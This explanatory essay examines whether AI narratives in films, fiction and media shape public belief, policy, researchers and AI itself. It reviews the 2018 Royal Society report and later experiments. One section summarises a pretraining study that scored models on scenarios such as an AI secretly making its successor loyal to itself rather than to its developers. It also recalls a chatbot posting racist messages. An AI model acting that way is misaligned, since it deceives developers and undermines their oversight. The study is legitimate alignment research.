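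The journal article *Who makes AI?* calls all nine female figures "women" in its summary, but one is an alien in a *Transformers* film and another is an emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie*. The 107 male figures include nine companies led by men and ten robots, aliens, animals or AIs. Counting only humans barely changes the result, leaving seven women among 95 people, or 7%.

The researchers compared the 8% share of women among AI creators in these films with an estimate that women make up 22% of AI professionals worldwide. The comparison is a little unfair, because the films span a century and the workforce is recent. The first female AI creator in the films is Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997), so all nine women come from the last quarter of the period and the share in recent films must be higher than 8%. *Conceiving Ada* came out in the same year but was not influential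 enough to be included.

No woman was the sole director of any of the 142 films, though two were co-directed by a woman and a man. The researchers recorded directors' gender as they presented it when a film came out, which presumably explains why Lana and Lilly Wachowski, who later came out as trans women, are not counted as female directors of *The Matrix*.

The researchers also found that 37 of the 38 scientists portrayed as geniuses were male, but about 35 would be male by chance if 92% of all the scientists are. The descriptions of the women are more revealing. Three work for a man, one is the wife of a male genius and another is the daughter of one. In *Transcendence*, Evelyn Caster has a doctorate and knows enough to rebuild her husband's AI system, but a fan who asks for "Dr Caster's" autograph means only her husband's.

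This is good evidence about who appears in popular films about AI. It does not show that the films keep women out of AI, because the researchers inferred that effect from other research and did not study any viewers. One experimental study found that women lose interest in a field when people describe it as needing brilliance. Steinke's *Adolescent Girls' STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals* (2017) reviews how television has under-represented women in science and engineering. In a survey, 63% of women working in those fields said that Dana Scully of *The X-Files* was a role model. But 21st Century Fox, whose studio made the series, was a partner in that survey, and women who had already chosen such a career cannot tell us much about those who did not. An effect on careers is plausible, but nobody knows how large it is.

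### Stories from other countries

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) started Global AI Narratives to study how cultures outside the English-speaking West imagine intelligent machines. According to CFI, the project ran from 2018 to 2022 with money from the Leverhulme Trust, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the AI company DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives* page lists its grant as $229,960.

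The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence planned ten workshops, each in a different region outside the UK and North America. According to its *Global AI Narratives* page, it wanted to bring together local science fiction scholars, artists, AI researchers, philosophers and anthropologists. Dihal's early schedule, in slides hosted by the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, began with Japan and Singapore.

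The main result was *Imagining AI* (2023), a 25-chapter book edited by Cave and Dihal. Its subjects include Soviet science fiction, Indigenous ideas of AI, and what Abeba Birhane calls the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa. The coverage is uneven. China has four chapters, while South Asia has one, about the fiction of Satyajit Ray. Still, most contributors write about places that the 2018 report left out.

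That report contrasted Britain, where the usual picture of an intelligent machine is the Terminator, with Japan, where it is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat from a children's comic. The team said that Japanese fiction also gives AI a body, but more often portrays it as a friend or a tool than as a slave. The report gave no source for the comparison, which sets a killer from a film for adults against a character for children. British fiction has friendly robots too, such as K-9, the robot dog in *Doctor Who*.

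The contrast is partly true. For *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, Gray (2026) interviewed a retired man in Tokyo who lives with a small companion robot. He said that characters like Doraemon had made the idea of a robot in the family seem normal, and that Japanese people might feel this more strongly than others. The anthropologist Daniel White wrote in *Anthropology News* that Japanese engineers also try to build robots that express *kokoro*, or heart.

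But in Gray's summary, White and Hirofumi Katsuno, who wrote the book's chapter on Japanese robots, regard the emphasis on heart as a way engineers make Japan different, as well as a sign that it already is. The chapter's subtitle refers to "the politics of cultural difference". Gray also cites Jennifer Robertson, who has challenged the assumption that Japan naturally loves robots and shown how the government and companies promote the idea. In *Haptic Creatures*, Katsuno and White (2022) call real relationships between people and robots in Japan "far more conflicted and complex" than popular fiction suggests. In an interview with Robertson, White said that some people in Japan find the idea of living closely with robots creepy.

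Japanese fiction is also more varied than Doraemon. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with Japanese critics and writers to choose 115 fictional AIs, from Japan and elsewhere. One type they found was infrastructure, and they mention Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*, about an AI service that runs over the telephone network and has no friendly face. The 2018 contrast is therefore a poor guide to what Japanese people think about robots, though it is a useful reminder that not every culture imagines AI as the Terminator.

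### What might change the stories

The team, which did not want to control what people say about AI, suggested bringing in new storytellers and pointed to existing networks such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. This most directly addresses who writes the stories, but Park's argument also applies, since a new author who has to sell a script to the same studios may write much the same film.

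The team also wanted new images of intelligence. It suggested ant and bee colonies, or human organisations such as businesses, because these are better models for AI that is spread across many machines. (It also listed the octopus among animals that live in colonies, though most octopuses live alone.) Better Images of AI, a free online picture library that opened in 2021, puts part of this idea into practice with alternatives to white robots and glowing brains. The library is a sensible response to the economic problem, since an editor in a hurry will use whatever is easy to find, but it cannot do much about a chatbot's voice or dialect.

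The team also suggested telling stories about everyday uses of AI, and academics outside the project have asked for the same thing. Some complain that killer robots and superintelligence distract people from the modest benefits of AI in farming, deliveries and medicine, and from its use in policing and surveillance. They also want people to ask who is telling a story and what they stand to gain, because technology companies are powerful storytellers. Some admit that many of the missing stories would be boring. In 2020 several of them thought that superintelligence belonged in science fiction, a view that is much harder to defend now.

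People can now generate a picture instead of searching for one, but the results may be no less stereotyped. *Seeing Is Believing?*, from December 2025, compares AI-generated pictures of doctors in 30 specialties with the workforce of the National Health Service in England. Men made up 82% of the doctors in the pictures and 47% of the real ones. Neither of the two image generators produced any female general practitioners. The study covers only doctors, so it does not show how these tools would depict a robot or an AI engineer, but it does show that they can exaggerate an old stereotype even when most people in the profession are women.

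## Whether stories change opinion, policy and AI itself

A stereotyped picture of a doctor or a robot does harm mainly if it changes what people think or do. In the 2018 report, the Royal Society and CFI team wrote that fictional and non-fictional narratives alike "have real-world effects", and most of its advice depends on that. The team never set out the argument in steps, but it comes to this:

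1. Stories shape what people believe about AI.
2. Those beliefs shape how governments regulate AI, who funds it and whether people adopt it.
3. Stories also shape the people who build AI.
4. Better stories and more public dialogue would therefore improve the results.

The team stated these effects as a finding, but in its list of topics for future research it also asked for studies to "develop the evidence base" for them.

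### What people believe about AI

The team relied on a House of Lords committee report, *AI in the UK* (2018), for evidence that stories influence the public. The report said that many AI researchers and other witnesses blamed Hollywood and sensational journalism for an unduly negative view of AI. This is opinion, much of it from people who would like the public to be keener on their work. One witness, Will Slocombe of the University of Liverpool, had also spoken at the project's first workshop, so the source was not fully independent. In the UK survey by Cave and colleagues, only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when describing AI, though people may not know where their ideas came from.

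Experiments are a better guide. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, 718 of whom had read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles, either about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions, one more anthropomorphic than the other. For example, some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

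Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The human-like wording had little or no effect. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

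The remaining 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though films are supposed to have created this fear. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. They also asked different questions about safety testing the second time, which could explain part of that change. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

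The experiment did not test the effect of decades of film. Most participants in both groups had presumably known about the Terminator for years, and the whole task took only 38 minutes on average. The two versions also had the same content, whereas a film gives its audience a plot, a face and a voice. The experiment is some evidence against blaming human-like wording, but it did not test human-like pictures. If anything, it supports the team's concern with what happens in the stories, since the content of the warnings did change minds.

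The team also worried that "false fears" would overshadow problems that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) shared this worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the idea between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly in the United States, with some in Britain. One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Other groups saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none.

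In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

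This counts against the simplest version of the team's worry, that people have a fixed supply of concern and waste it on robots. It doesn't settle what happens in institutions, where funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. People may stay just as worried about biased software while newspapers and parliaments spend their limited time on something else.

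### Regulation, funding and adoption

The team thought stories could affect policy because politicians might respond to stories the public believes, or believe the stories themselves. Inflated hopes could lead funders to overfund a fashionable field at the expense of others, or lead governments to leave an industry alone when it needed rules. False fears could lead to regulation that stifles useful technology or targets something harmless. These effects are all possible, but the team expected too much regulation from some stories and too little from others, and thought extreme hopes and extreme fears were both common, so almost any policy would fit its account.

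Its evidence was the three case studies from the second workshop.

Excitement about nuclear power led people to expect fast progress, and their disappointment when progress was slower affected policy and investment. Images of mushroom clouds and the invisible threat of radiation influenced how policymakers judged and regulated the risks. The team concluded that people discussing a new technology should have a range of credible scenarios to refer to. It also conceded that extreme fear can be useful, as some participants thought it had been for nuclear safety.

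Supporters of genetically modified crops promised rice with added vitamin A and drought-resistant plants. Critics asked who was developing the crops and who would profit, and some preferred small-scale, local farming. The team concluded that wider anger about corporations or the legacy of colonialism may draw debate away from a technology's "actual risks and benefits".

Climate change showed that how people frame a problem affects the solutions they consider. Those who see it as a technical problem may look to geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), while others want changes in politics or behaviour. Its effects unfold over decades, which can make people feel powerless or uninterested. For climate change, the team recommended clear models that show the uncertainties, the possible futures and the effects of different actions.

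These are useful observations from people who had been there, but they cannot show that stories caused the outcomes. Nuclear power had real accidents, including Windscale in 1957 and Chernobyl in 1986, and governments would surely have tightened safety rules after those regardless of what films people had seen. To separate the effect of the stories from that of the events, the team needed a comparison, such as two countries with the same technology and different stories about it. GM crops offered an obvious one, because American farmers adopted them widely while much of Europe resisted, but the team did not use it.

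The GM case may not be about stories at all. It is reasonable to ask who profits from a crop, because that is one of its actual benefits and risks. The House of Lords committee's simpler account was that companies struggled to explain what shoppers would gain from the crops, and people concluded that large corporations would benefit most.

The concession about nuclear safety is also more important than the team suggested. The team started the project partly because fearful stories about AI were common. If fear helped to make reactors safer, frightening stories about AI might do some good too. Yet the team listed only harmful consequences of false fears about AI.

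### Whether the project influenced policy

There is little sign that the project changed policy, partly because the Lords committee published its report on 16 April 2018, nearly eight months before the project's own came out. The committee ceased to exist when it published its report, according to the UK Parliament website. It had visited CFI in November 2017. Stephen Cave wrote most of the evidence that CFI sent it, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, another Cambridge centre.

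The committee had already put forward much of the project's argument. It wrote that popular portrayals of AI were "light-years away" from a more mundane reality, and it reported witnesses' worries that remote threats were distracting people and that AI could meet the same hostility as GM crops. CFI may have helped to form these views, but the committee cited other witnesses for them. It praised CFI instead for bringing AI researchers together with people from other disciplines. Dihal quoted that passage in slides hosted by the ITU.

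The committee concluded that the government should not intervene in how the media report on AI or try to promote an entirely positive view of it. In its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), published that June, the UK Government spoke of working towards "a more constructive narrative around AI", which comes fairly close to what the committee had warned against. The response predates the project's report, although a civil servant from one of the departments responsible for the response had spoken at the project's fourth workshop the month before.

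Politicians believe that stories matter. *Hollywood has ‘helped to fan flames of fear about AI’, peers hear* (Lynch, 2024) reports on a Lords debate in March 2024 about a bill to regulate AI, in which members heard that films such as *The Terminator* had influenced people's hopes and fears about the technology. This is evidence of what politicians say about films, but nobody has shown that a film changed how any of them voted.

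### Stories as evidence

Team members Sarah Dillon and Claire Craig later argued that policymakers should use stories deliberately. The 2018 report announced their book under the working title *Listen: Taking Stories Seriously*, and it appeared in 2021 as *Storylistening*. In a piece about the book's launch, also titled *Storylistening*, Dillon and Craig (2022) argued that stories create new knowledge and belong alongside other forms of public reasoning.

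In their proposal, a storylistener tries to learn from existing stories, whereas a storyteller uses a story to persuade. Their paper on climate change, also called *Storylistening*, describes "narrative evidence" as what experts produce when they engage critically with stories and with other people's responses to them. Decision-makers would then weigh it alongside other kinds of evidence. For example, a civil servant planning for the failure of a national computer system might ask a literary scholar what "The Machine Stops" suggests about depending on a single machine.

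This is a more interesting use of fiction than correcting its mistakes, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2018 report. If Forster's story is worth consulting about dependence, *The Terminator* may be worth consulting about loss of control, yet the team had treated that film mainly as a source of error. Policymakers would need a way to decide which stories are informative, and critics can read the same film in opposite ways, as Park did from Cave and Dihal. In the *Journal of the British Academy* in June 2022, Dillon and Craig acknowledged that it was still unclear how to gather evidence from the humanities and bring it into public decisions, and they offered storylistening as a framework for doing so. Storylistening is a proposal for how stories should inform policy, so it isn't evidence that they already do.

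### The people who build AI

Beth Singler told the University of Cambridge that most AI stories are by and for young White men, and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". The team's main evidence is *What AI researchers read* (2023), for which Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. The paper identifies six areas in which literature plays a part: what researchers choose to study, why they chose the career, and how they form a community, explain their work, think about ethics and imagine future societies with AI.

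Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard called this a pilot study and combined the interviews with evidence others had published. The list is a good guide to where to look for influence, but twenty people's memories of what they read cannot show how strong the influence is, or whether someone who had never read a science fiction novel would have built anything different. In 2018 the team had asked for a large survey to settle this.

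Dihal told the University of Cambridge that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov invented as a storytelling device. Finn (2026) notes in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alluded to the film *Her* when introducing a new ChatGPT model. Altman clearly thought the film would help people to understand the product, or to want it, but the allusion doesn't establish whether the film affected the design.

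### Stories as training text

Stories can also enter an AI system directly, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI. The team did not discuss this route in the 2018 report, but Dillon mentioned it in the University of Cambridge's feature on the project, saying that more diverse stories could feed into "the language and data" behind AI systems. Dillon's examples were about prejudice and included a Microsoft chatbot that had posted racist and sexist messages in 2016. The idea that machines might learn to misbehave from stories about misbehaving machines came up later.

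Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by building language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The researchers varied the text used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out most writing about AI. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus millions of documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

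The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning it goes against what the developers want. Some scenarios came from articles and podcasts, and the added documents described similar ones. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no matching documents for those. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

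| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added text on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples had a much smaller effect. They raised the figure from 45% to 51% on questions that resembled the added documents, and not at all on the others. Both scores are close to the 50% a model would get by choosing at random between the two options.

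Developers normally train a model further to follow instructions and behave safely. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained with the bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained with ordinary text, though they found that other ways of adding bad examples had a lasting effect. The benefit of the good examples mostly survived. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained with ordinary text.

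The filter removed news, research and most other writing about AI along with text about fictional villains such as HAL, about 9% of the pretraining text in all. The improvement might have come from removing text about fictional villains, safety researchers' own warnings, or both, so the result doesn't show that *The Terminator* makes AI dangerous. The researchers also measured choices in short written scenarios, which may be a poor guide to what a more capable system does when it can act.

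Still, this is the best controlled evidence that writing about AI can change AI, through a route that the 2018 report left out. Developers can use this route without persuading anyone in the film industry. According to Finn, Anthropic has begun training some models on invented stories in which AI assistants give sound advice in morally difficult situations.

### Dialogue instead of control

The team wrote that trying to control public narratives for human audiences is "neither achievable nor desirable". It recommended new authors and images, more honesty about uncertainty, and more chances for people to discuss AI.

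The team advised people who write or speak about AI to make clear how confident they are, since confidence varies by technology and time period. It also asked them to consider how to make a story exciting without adding to hype. This is good advice, though the team did not follow it in its own forecast of human-like AI. Agreeing on credible scenarios, an idea from the nuclear case, carries a similar risk, because experts who did so in 2018 might well have left out the progress of the next eight years.

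The team wanted dialogue in which researchers and the public would meet and produce new stories together. Its examples were the Royal Society's own public dialogue and lectures, citizens' juries on automated decisions run by the RSA (a British charity), and a project on the future of work by the innovation foundation Nesta that focused on workers' views. It also suggested training scientists to talk to the media and including money for public engagement in large research grants. The team described what these schemes did but gave no evidence that they left people better informed or led to better decisions. The Royal Society's dialogue did at least show what people wanted to know about AI, which is useful to policymakers even if the stories do not change.

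The team was also unclear about what a better result would be. In its report, the team wanted a well-founded debate, but the Royal Society announced the report with a call to diversify portrayals of AI "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". These aims can conflict. If a company plans to use AI to mislead customers, a good public discussion ought to make people trust that company less. Several witnesses had told the Lords committee that simply building trust was the wrong goal, because some uses of AI would not deserve it. The historian David Edgerton warned the government against trying to make people "embrace changes that are dictated from above".
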